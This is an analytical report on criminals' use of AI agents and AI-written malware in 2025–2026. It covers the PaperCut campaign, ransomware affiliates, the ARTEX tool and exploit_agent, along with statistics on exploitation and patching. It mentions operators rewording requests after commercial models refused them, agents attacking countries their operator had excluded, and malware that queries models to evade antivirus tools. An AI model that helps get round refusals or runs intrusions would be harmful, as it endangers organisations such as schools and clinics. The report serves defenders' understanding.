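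The criminal supplied the way in, the goal and a set of instructions prepared in advance. Planning, building and running the theft took less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says investigators usually associate that speed with larger, better-funded groups. However, nobody knows how long the same criminal would have taken without AI. Most of the time saved was probably in the building stage, since scanning software was already automatic.

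The harm is also hard to judge. The agents took thousands of third-party logins, but infostealers already steal logins in bulk, and many of those are never used. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and have benefited from it. That may well be true, but it is an assumption, and a case like this can't show how common such attacks are.

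### PaperCut: 395 organisations

On 31 August 2026 an attacker began using AI to write exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, software that schools, universities and companies use to track and charge for printing. The attacker then had AI agents carry out most of the break-ins. The account comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems across the internet to record attacks. Its paper *Agents Gone Wild* describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking. The attacker was unlikely to be a beginner, because GreyNoise had been tracking one of the addresses involved since early July, when it was already being used against five other makers' products.

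The attacker set up a private test network containing the vulnerable software to test the exploits before using them on real victims. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours, and had administrator control of a whole network two hours later. At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

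The 26-second figure is the most striking but probably the least informative about AI, because an ordinary program can send a working exploit to many servers at once, and criminals were doing this long before language models. The four-hour figure matters more because it includes the time spent writing and testing the exploits. That speed also has a precedent in the Log4j attacks, although Log4j was unusually easy to exploit.

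The agents were much better at getting in than at going further:

| What the attacker achieved | Victims |
|---|---|
| Broke into at least one PaperCut server (440 servers in total) | 395 |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 |
| Copied secrets from the operating system or the network's central accounts | 147 |
| Gained administrator control of the whole network | 12 |

Only 3 per cent of the break-ins led to control of the whole network, which is what a gang usually wants before it launches ransomware. When the agents got that far, they took between 5 and 144 minutes. One American high school completely lost control of its network seven minutes after the first access, too fast for most schools to react.

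Of the five measures of outpacing, the campaign scores very high on victims per operator. Its success rate is unknown, because the 395 are only the organisations where the first step worked. It's also unknown whether the campaign made any money, and GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access, steal data or deploy ransomware.

The attacker also had little control over who the victims were. Just over half, 204, were in education, because PaperCut has many customers there. By Herley's reasoning, choosing organisations by their printing software is a poor way to find the few that will pay. An access broker could still sell access to the most valuable victims and ignore the rest.

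The agents did not keep to the attacker's limits. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, most of them in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Pakistan, all on the list. Russian-speaking criminals usually avoid victims at home so that the local police will leave them alone, so this mistake could have serious consequences for the attacker. Yu and colleagues' testers also had trouble keeping their agents within set limits. Criminals care less than professional testers about permission, but they also have reasons to want agents to follow such limits.

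### Were the PaperCut flaws still zero-days?

Accounts of the campaign can give the impression that AI agents attacked with zero-days. Riley, for example, writes that attackers exploited the two flaws as zero-days in late August and then describes the AI campaign. Both statements are correct, but the dates show that they concern different attacks:

- **27 August:** PaperCut warned customers that attackers were exploiting its software and released patches, as Greig (2026), in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks*, reported. A university's security team had supplied the information that helped the company reproduce the problem.
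- **28 August:** The flaws were in the public record. The French government's security agency issued a notice, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Papercut*, and one of the two flaws appeared in the CVE catalogue.
- **29 August:** A second emergency patch was available because the first had fallen short, according to posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2026-81578* (2026).
- **31 August:** The AI campaign began.

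Whoever attacked PaperCut's customers before 27 August exploited the flaws as zero-days. When the AI campaign began four days later, the flaws were n-days because patches were public. Some customers may have remained vulnerable during those four days because they had installed only the first patch and believed they were safe. PaperCut later replaced the emergency patches with regular updates, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026).

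No published evidence connects the first attackers with the person behind the agents. The campaign is therefore an example of someone quickly applying AI to known flaws, which fits GTIG's argument about n-days. It doesn't show that agents found new flaws. Defenders were about as fast. Riley reports that security researchers, including the company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure.

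For victims, a four-day-old flaw may have been little different from a zero-day, since organisations typically take weeks to patch. But an organisation that installed the second patch that weekend, or took its PaperCut server off the public internet as the company advised, would have been much better protected.

### Ransomware affiliates who approved every step

In October the security company SOCRadar described a Russian-speaking operation run by affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The operation had targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

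These criminals kept much closer control of their agents. A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and the AI carried the steps out. The AI also kept notes on victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack. The operators had left a directory open to the internet, where SOCRadar found 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, or about 62 a session. When some of the commercial models refused requests, the operators reworded the requests and tried again.

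Much of the operation's success had little to do with AI. It got in through flaws in internet-facing systems such as remote-access software, including one flaw from 2024. SOCRadar called the reuse of passwords "the main force multiplier". At one victim, a single reused password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security software. An affiliate with that password would have done a lot of damage without an agent. According to the operators' logs, the operation had mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

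The 62 organisations are targets, and SOCRadar's figure is an estimate, so the number that suffered a serious break-in could be considerably lower. The stolen files came first from finance, personnel, legal and executive departments, which suits extortion. The affiliates' earnings are not public.

The people with the most obvious plan for making money also approved every step. An affiliate may spend days on a victim worth a large ransom, and a careless action can alert the victim or damage data that the affiliate hoped to sell back. The PaperCut attacker had hundreds of victims who each took little effort, and could tolerate mistakes with most of them. One operation of each type can't establish a pattern, but if the pattern holds, criminals may keep supervising their most valuable attacks even after agents can carry them out alone.

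### The spread of ARTEX

The cases described so far involved systems that particular criminals had built, but anyone could download ARTEX, an agent platform for penetration testing. Its developer, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, published it in the summer of 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an alert the FBI issued on 13 November. Both criminals and state-backed groups had used ARTEX against targets in dozens of sectors.

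ARTEX can automate most of an intrusion, from studying the target to copying its data. The FBI said some attacks had gone from first targeting to privileged access, meaning control beyond an ordinary user's, in under three hours. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces the alert, gives two examples of harm. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. An attack on customers of a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The second figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked.

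According to the alert, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is the alert's most important claim for the debate over uplift, because if beginners are running such attacks, that counts against the middle view. RAND's retest makes the claim believable, but the two examples don't show how skilled the attackers were, and some ARTEX users were certainly not beginners, since they included state-backed groups.

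On 8 October the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and withdrew it. The withdrawal came too late to have much effect, because an English translation appeared the same day and other people kept copies and made their own versions, including a commercial one.

Researchers at the security company Intezer estimated the spread of ARTEX by counting its control panels visible from the internet. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), fewer than 10 new panels appeared each week in August, and between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week after the developer removed the code. By 24 November the total had reached 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the removal.

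Many of the 8,427 panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and a panel is counted again whenever its owner moves it to another server, so the total is not a count of attackers. Half the panels stayed online for eight days or less, so many people may have tried ARTEX and lost interest. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the count, which is a better guide to current use, although it leaves out panels hidden from the internet. The FBI's lower figure of 1,600 dates from early November.

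The rise also doesn't prove that the withdrawal made things worse, since news coverage of the attacks was growing at the same time and would have attracted both criminals and defenders. The numbers do show that the developer could no longer stop the tool's spread, because nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied. An AI company, by contrast, can ban an account, as Anthropic did with the 2025 extortionist.

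The alert came out during a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority, and the publicity led to suspicion that ARTEX was involved. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting ARTEX to any of the failures.

In early December the FBI widened its warning to cover similar tools. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but require a person to approve payments. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise these "largely automated" attacks, and that the FBI's notice named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

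### From patch to attack without a person

On 16 November GTIG reported a system that went further than the others, named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. Whenever the makers of popular web applications announced patches, the system compared the old and new code, looked for the mistake that the patch corrected, wrote an exploit and ran it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes GTIG as saying attackers had done this "without a human in the loop for the first time".

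A person had still built or assembled the system, connected it to several AI models and paid for or stolen access to them. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A note in Russian called the set-up a "pilot", so it may have been an early trial. Another note, which Riley quotes, was an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like advice from an AI assistant that had written the file. If so, the operator may have needed help even to configure the attack.

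The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator kept password-guessing programs on the same machine, so some or all of that data could have come from something other than the unattended system's attacks. The discovery is good evidence that the system was attacking real websites, but weaker evidence that it did so successfully or often.

This may contradict what GTIG said in September, depending on which account of that statement one reads. SiliconANGLE reported that month that GTIG had seen no "fully autonomous attack pipelines" used against real targets. By that wording, the November report describes what GTIG had not seen two months earlier, and Riley presents it that way. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that GTIG had seen nobody run a system that both discovered zero-days and exploited them without help.

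exploit_agent began with a patch, so the software's maker already knew about the flaw, and some customers had already fixed it. The system was rediscovering a mistake that somebody else had found, although GTIG calls this vulnerability "discovery". Between September and November, GTIG saw for the first time a system take every step from reading a patch to launching an exploit without a person in between. It had still not reported a criminal system doing the same with a flaw that nobody knew about.

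Google was less careful with the distinction in its publicity. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) declares a new era on the basis of one exposed server, which is an important first but a small basis for that claim. The page announcing the findings also promotes Google's AI security products.

The other agent attacks in the November report were less independent. In one, an attacker used an open-source agent tool for parts of an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. In another, someone used a customised tool to scan organisations across Asia for flaws from late August to early October. Such tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adjust when something fails, but GTIG says they "trade stealth for velocity". They leave behind distinctive traffic and code, which makes them easier to catch. This agrees with Irregular's test results on evasion.

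### How investigators know, and whom they miss

The cases came to light in different ways, and the evidence that AI was involved varies a good deal in strength:

| Case | How it came to light | Main evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Anthropic monitored its own users | Records of the sessions |
| Login bypass, May 2026 | GTIG obtained the exploit | The style of the code and the invented score |
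| Six-hour login theft | Mandiant investigated a break-in | The agents and their instructions, which ran in the victim's cloud systems |
| PaperCut | GreyNoise was tracking the attacker's address | The attacker's tools and test network |
| Ransomware affiliates | The operators left a directory exposed | 8,257 logged messages |
| exploit_agent | The operator left a server exposed | The system itself |

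Session records are the strongest evidence, because they show who proposed each step and who carried it out. Code style is weaker evidence, because a programmer's tidy work may look machine-written and a criminal can delete a model's notes in seconds. Speed alone proves little, since ordinary programs are fast too.

Two of the six cases are public only because somebody left a server exposed by mistake. CyberInsider describes another exposed server, where an AI system had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys. These discoveries over-represent careless people, as does Talos's collection of attackers' files.

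To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 crews use agents, 80 of them careful and 20 careless. If one in four careless crews exposes its files, but only one in 80 careful crews does, researchers would find five careless crews and one careful one. Careless crews would then make up five sixths of the known cases, despite being only a fifth of all crews.

The public cases probably understate how skilled criminals are, because the best ones are missing from them.

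On the other hand, reported cases could overstate how common AI attacks are. An agent records what it does, so careless criminals who use one leave far better evidence than those who work by hand. Security companies also have much more reason to publicise an AI attack than another intrusion with a stolen password. Six striking cases in 15 months don't establish whether AI agents are behind a large share of serious attacks or a very small one.

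Criminals' agents may also be less independent than the public cases suggest. A criminal who checks every step has more chances to notice an open server, an attack on the wrong country or a noisy scan, while a system left to run alone can repeat the same mistake until a researcher finds it. Supervision doesn't always prevent such mistakes, since the ransomware affiliates reviewed each step and were still careless. But these methods are most likely to miss criminals who use agents as assistants and clean up after them.

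## Whether attacks are speeding up faster than repairs

A handful of known cases can't show whether attackers in general are exploiting more flaws, or exploiting them sooner. The best recent figures come from a GTIG study dated 30 September 2026, which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Greig reports that 141 vulnerabilities were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Repairs are harder to follow, because the broadest data on how fast organisations patch end in 2025, before the strongest models appeared.

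### More attacks, but a smaller share of flaws

Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers had used 0.23 per cent of 2026's flaws. The share was probably higher in 2025, at about 0.3 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines two trackers' figures, dividing GTIG's 127 exploited flaws by the 40,085 flaws that VulnCheck counted for that year.

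The share fell because the average number of disclosures roughly doubled, while the average number of exploited flaws rose by about 70 per cent, from 10.5 a month to 18. A clinic's risk depends on how many flaws in its own software attackers are using. If researchers disclose another 10,000 minor flaws that criminals don't use, the share will fall without making the clinic any safer.

The 0.23 per cent will also rise as attackers exploit more of the flaws already disclosed. GTIG's count ended only days after the late-August disclosures, and more than a third of the flaws that VulnCheck first saw under attack in 2025 had been public for over a year. GTIG's totals are also much lower than those of VulnCheck, which counted 422 exploited 2025 flaws. Changes over time in one tracker's figures are therefore more useful than the figures themselves.

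GTIG's figures also show that the whole rise in exploited flaws was in those it rates high-risk, meaning that an attacker could do direct, notable damage with them and would face no major obstacle. Attackers exploited 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. They exploited 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. High-risk flaws made up only about 3 per cent of disclosures in August.

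Attackers also had more high-risk flaws to choose from, as disclosures of such flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). The larger supply could explain much of the extra exploitation even if attackers were writing exploits no faster than before. Analysts may also be more likely to rate a flaw high-risk once they know that attackers are using it, which would exaggerate the pattern.

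GTIG's data do not establish that AI is behind this supply. Half of the flaws that GTIG thinks AI found would let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. GTIG rated 39 per cent of the AI-found flaws low-risk and 58 per cent medium, against 69 and 28 per cent of the rest, which leaves about 3 per cent of each group rated higher. AI-found flaws were therefore more serious on average, but no more likely to be among the worst. GTIG attributes the difference largely to where researchers point their agents, and says that public records miss many of the flaws AI finds.

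### Twenty-two zero-days in August

GTIG counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, against an average of about eight a month in 2025. It also says that a flood of zero-days is not what drove the year's increase. The two statements are compatible because the second describes all eight months together. Mascellino gives the monthly averages, from which the figure for n-days follows by subtraction:

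| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

N-days nearly tripled and account for 60 per cent of the increase, while zero-days rose by less than 40 per cent. More than half of the additional zero-days came in August, and the other seven months averaged just over nine zero-days each. Zero-days were still the larger group, at 11 of the 18.

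One month is weak evidence of a trend, but 22 zero-days in August is too many to dismiss as ordinary variation. If zero-days appeared independently at about nine a month, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand months. But zero-days often come in related groups, and the 22 may include the two PaperCut flaws that attackers were using before the patch of 27 August. The count also includes attacks by spies, and Google warns that its zero-day figures can change as investigators discover past incidents. If the autumn months resemble August, GTIG's description of the year will need revising.

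### What else could have raised the counts

Disclosures were already growing quickly before AI models could find many flaws. Greig cites CISA figures showing that annual submissions to the main American vulnerability database rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, submissions were a third higher than a year earlier.

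That growth doesn't fully explain the number of CVEs that followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gave a forecast of 50,000 to 70,000 CVEs for the year. By September there were more than 67,000, and experts were projecting 96,000 for the year. Automated discovery is the obvious possible explanation for the difference, but nobody can measure its contribution directly because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found.

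Some of the rise comes from how a few companies publish. Greig reports that many of the disclosures in 2026 came from a handful of makers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. For high-risk flaws, GTIG points to a growing number of affected makers and to concentrated bursts of disclosures. When a large company releases months of fixes at once, the monthly total jumps even though its programmers made the mistakes years apart.

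New kinds of software also bring new flaws. GTIG tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, compared with fewer than 600 in all of 2025. These were still only about one in forty of the year's disclosures, and attackers are known to have used only a handful.

Counts of exploited flaws depend on somebody noticing the attack, so better detection can look like more crime. Google Cloud reports that in Mandiant's investigations, the share of organisations that first detected an intrusion themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent in 2025. Publicity about AI hacking has presumably made investigators look harder since then. But better detection alone would not explain why only high-risk flaws showed the increase, unless investigators were also concentrating on those.

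The security company Rapid7 found a similar surge in disclosures with no matching surge in attacks. In Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026), Rapid7's Christiaan Beek says that disclosures of high-severity flaws doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, while the number with confirmed exploitation fell slightly to 40. He calls AI "a hyper-efficient scanner" but not yet an autonomous weapon. However, the same article gives a rise of up to 40 per cent in newly exploited vulnerabilities. The two exploitation figures may refer to different comparisons, or one may be wrong, so Rapid7's numbers are weak evidence against GTIG's.

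### BeyondTrust: six groups in a week

The flaw that Hacktron AI's agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public in February 2026. It let someone without a password run commands on the systems hosting the software, and GTIG saw six groups exploiting it within a week. The attackers took greater control of the machines, copied data and installed malware. Some of the malware mined cryptocurrency, which suggests that at least some of the attackers wanted money.

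How much harm the agent's discovery caused depends on what would have happened without it. The flaw might have gone unnoticed for years, in which case disclosure gave six groups a way in they would not have had. Or one of those groups might have found it first and used it as a zero-day, which becomes more likely as criminals get more capable models.

The speed of the attacks is clearer. An administrator would probably have escaped all six groups by installing the fix on the day of disclosure, but would have been exposed to all of them by waiting two weeks for the next scheduled maintenance.

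BeyondTrust may also be an unusual case. GTIG describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator but does not call them a trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Many of the 442 are recent, so the number exploited could grow.

### What an average time to exploit leaves out

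Time to exploit appears to have fallen sharply. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant counts from the patch's release, so a negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was available. VulnCheck counts from the day the flaw enters the CVE catalogue, which may be different.

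The figure of minus seven days is a mean, which a few extreme cases can shift a long way. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws five days after the patch, but spies started using a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, yet customers had five days to patch each of the other nine. Mandiant's figure is also poor evidence about AI. Google Cloud says it does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

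Extreme cases have little effect on a median, but it can still mislead here because exploited flaws fall into two very different groups. In VulnCheck's 2025 data, attackers used 29 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, another 9 per cent within a month, and the rest later. The median therefore lies somewhere between one month and one year. A clinic that planned around it would expect to have weeks to repair each flaw, and would be unprepared for almost three in ten of the flaws that attackers use.

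GTIG's data have the opposite problem. More than half of the exploited flaws in its count were zero-days in both 2025 and 2026, so the median time to exploit can't be later than the patch in either year. The median wouldn't change even if attackers cut the time they need to exploit an n-day from a month to an hour, which is the change defenders worry about. And if n-day attacks keep growing until zero-days fall below half, the median could become positive and suggest that defenders had gained time.

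Zero-days and n-days are more useful to consider separately. The most important measure for a zero-day is the number of victims before the patch, while for an n-day it is the number of systems still vulnerable when large-scale attacks begin, which may be well after the first recorded attack. At least two groups used Microsoft's SharePoint flaws as zero-days in 2025, and three more began exploiting them after the patches came out in late July. An average would include only the earliest group's attack.

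### How long repairs take

Verizon's median time to completely fix a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before. The security company Qualys, which supplied more than a billion patching records for Verizon's report over four years, measures repair differently. It tracks each flaw on each machine from the day CISA adds the flaw to the list. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35 per cent of these cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent looked unlikely to close at all.

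Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, which had not changed. This figure probably measures how long the typical computer takes to be patched, while the 43-day figure probably measures how long an organization takes to patch all of its computers. If a clinic patches most of its computers in the first week or so but overlooks an old server until day 43, the typical computer took about nine days and the clinic took 43, and an intruder could use that one server to get in during the delay.

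According to Qualys, defenders fell behind mainly because their workload grew. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than ever before, but the total number of cases rose by 78 per cent in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Some of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. The company also sells automated patching, so it stands to benefit from its conclusion that extra staff and better tools can't close the gap. Still, the 28-day figures are shares of the total, so a larger customer base would not by itself make them worse.

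Verizon's public statements differ on what caused the rise in exploitation. Its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says attackers are using AI to cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the company's researchers blame the rise more on organisations' inability to keep up with patching than on AI. The researchers' explanation fits the timing better, since their data stop in October 2025. It also means that repairs were already falling behind before attackers had the AI models of 2026.

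Based on Qualys's figures, about a third of the machines vulnerable to an n-day are still open four weeks after the patch, compared with nearly all of them on the first day. Starting attacks on the first day instead of four weeks later could therefore almost triple the number of available targets. This is a rough estimate because Qualys starts counting when CISA lists a flaw, by which time somebody is already exploiting it.

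In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days, partly because AI may shorten the time between patch and attack (CISA, 2026). The deadline applies when the affected system is exposed to the internet, an attacker can fully automate the exploit, the exploit gives control of the system, and there is evidence of real attacks. Because of the last condition, the strictest deadline starts only after somebody has become a victim. Agencies must also check whether intruders have already got in.

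In return, the order requires less work on other flaws. At one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws needed a three-day repair, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The order doesn't bind private companies, clinics or schools.

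### Repairs made with AI

The defenders' hope is that AI will remove flaws from software before criminals find them. Anthropic's programme publishes the most detailed figures, and they seem at first to contradict each other:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws in open-source software | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 reported to 281 projects | 97 | 6% |
| September | 26,153 findings in the public ledger | 202 | 0.8% |
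| 2 November | 37,966 findings in the public ledger | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | 5,087 identified in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

The figures for May come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), and those for late November from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck took the other two from Anthropic's ledger of findings.

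The ledger makes the programme look far less productive mainly because it includes many findings unseen by maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source programs. Dividing the fixes by all the findings is therefore a poor measure of how maintainers respond. The two sources also differ on the number of fixes. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, so it is unlikely that another 412 followed in the next four weeks. The sources probably use different counting methods, or the ledger is out of date. Even on the more favourable count, maintainers have fixed only about one flaw in eight.

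VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's statement that 94.2 per cent of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, because the ledger lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Definitions explain part of the discrepancy, since Anthropic's dashboard counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer decides not to fix it. This is a fair measure of whether the model can recognise a flaw, but it overstates how much new, useful work the programme produces.

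Outsiders can't see much of the repair work. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox suggest that such work can be substantial. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but an "issue" could be anything from an exploitable flaw to a minor configuration problem.

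There is less evidence for the other large developers. Recast Software counted 395 flaws that Google fixed in its Chrome browser in August 2026, but did not attribute the fixes to AI. In April OpenAI gave vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model adapted for security work, but that access does not show how many flaws they have repaired.

Even a complete count of fixes would not measure how many attacks they prevented. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it, and attackers ignore most flaws. But attack statistics leave out flaws that defenders fix before anyone exploits them, so GTIG's totals could be rising even while AI-assisted repair prevents many attacks.

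### More patches than people can handle

Before a customer is safe from a flaw, maintainers must confirm it and write a patch, and then users must install the patch. Faster discovery adds to the backlog at both stages.

Anthropic acknowledged in May that the bottleneck had become people's capacity to check reports and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, according to a news story reposted on longform.social. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* names two programmes that closed because they received too many reports. One was run by the makers of curl, a data-transfer program, and the other by HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report flaws.

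Bad reports take up much of this capacity. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said the first four months of 2026 brought a stream of inaccurate AI-written reports (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Newer models write mostly valid reports, but their mistakes are more convincing. Ficorilli said maintainers may find it easier to fix a plausible flaw than to work out whether it is real. If maintainers are doing this, some of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 were probably never dangerous.

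In October Anthropic tried to shorten the first queue with a free scanner that sends maintainers its findings and proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The fixes save maintainers some work. But no person reviews the reports before they go out, so the maintainers who have signed up have to check them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Other projects could see better results, because curl has had so many audits that little may be left to find.

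The second queue varies widely with the kind of software. Chrome updates itself, so most people receive hundreds of fixes a month without noticing. For a clinic's X-ray server, somebody usually has to test the patch, choose a time when no doctor is using the system and restart it. Rushing is risky because a patch can break a working system or, like PaperCut's first emergency fix, fail to close the hole. Agents may eventually take over some of this testing, but many small organisations have nobody to set them up.

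One response is to install fewer patches. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told a conference in August that security managers need to persuade their superiors that never patching some flaws "is an option". This is sensible when most flaws are never attacked, but it depends on predicting which ones will be. If models make exploits easy to write, attackers may start using flaws that once took too much effort to exploit, and past experience will become less useful for making those predictions.

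By convention, according to Anthropic, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The typical organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to finish patching, just under the 45-day interval. From January 2027, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws. A shorter period puts pressure on slow maintainers and makes sense if criminals' models are likely to find the same flaws anyway. But organisations that still need six weeks to install a patch could be vulnerable when the details become public.

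## Malware writing and criminals' access to strong models

Quick patching doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Once inside a network, though, the intruder usually needs malware to find, copy or lock valuable files. Criminals could already rent ransomware for a few hundred dollars or assemble it from leaked code, so a model that writes another ordinary program offers them little. AI would help them more if it produced malware that security software missed or that could do something new. How much AI helps also depends on which models criminals can get, because the makers of the best models run them on their own computers and can refuse requests and ban users.

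### Written with a model, or dependent on one

Most criminals who use AI for malware have a model write code in advance. The finished program runs without the model. A few programs instead send requests to a model while they run on the victim's computer, and act on the answers. Such a program could adapt to each victim, but it needs an internet connection and an account with an AI service. The service can close the account, and a security team may notice when a clinic's X-ray server starts contacting an AI company.

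The table covers four programs that Google listed in November 2025, two that Google added in February 2026 and three from Google's May report:

| Program | When the model contributes | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | In advance | Making malware look harmless | In use against Ukrainian organisations |
| COINBAIT | In advance | Imitating a cryptocurrency exchange to collect passwords | In use by criminals |
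| PROMPTFLUX | While running | Avoiding antivirus software | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | While running | Installing other malware unnoticed | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTLOCK | While running | Copying and locking files for ransom | Proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | While running | Collecting documents | In use by Russian state hackers against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | While running | Finding passwords and access keys | In use |
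| PROMPTSPY | While running | Operating an infected Android phone | Unclear; Google found no copies in its app store |

Spies account for much of the confirmed use of AI in malware. Google links CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM to suspected Russian groups, and PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google saw query an AI model in a live operation. PROMPTFLUX's file names suggest a profit-seeking author, but the program could not yet break into anything, and its author had switched off the function that let it rewrite itself. In February Google concluded that profit-seeking criminals were still experimenting and had made no breakthroughs in AI tools.

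For several of these programs, the model does little that a programmer couldn't. PROMPTSTEAL uses a model to obtain short commands for gathering files, which its developers could have written. The likely benefit is concealment, but the attempt can be clumsy. CANFAIL's code contained model-generated notes explaining which parts were unused filler.

PROMPTSPY is the clearest case of a new ability. It sends a model a description of what is on the phone's screen, and the model selects where to tap. Ordinary Android malware of this kind relies heavily on a person to do that, so PROMPTSPY could in principle let one criminal control many more phones. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, so the criminal doesn't need an account that an AI company could ban.

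### Whether AI malware gets past defences

Criminals want help avoiding detection. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the users, 560, had used Claude to develop malware, and 84 per cent had sought help avoiding defences of some kind. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

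*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the best count of results. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, analysed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12, or 3 per cent, had reached computers in everyday use. That figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent for ordinary malware. If 3 per cent of ordinary samples also get that far, AI makes no difference, but if only 1 per cent do, the AI samples are three times as successful.

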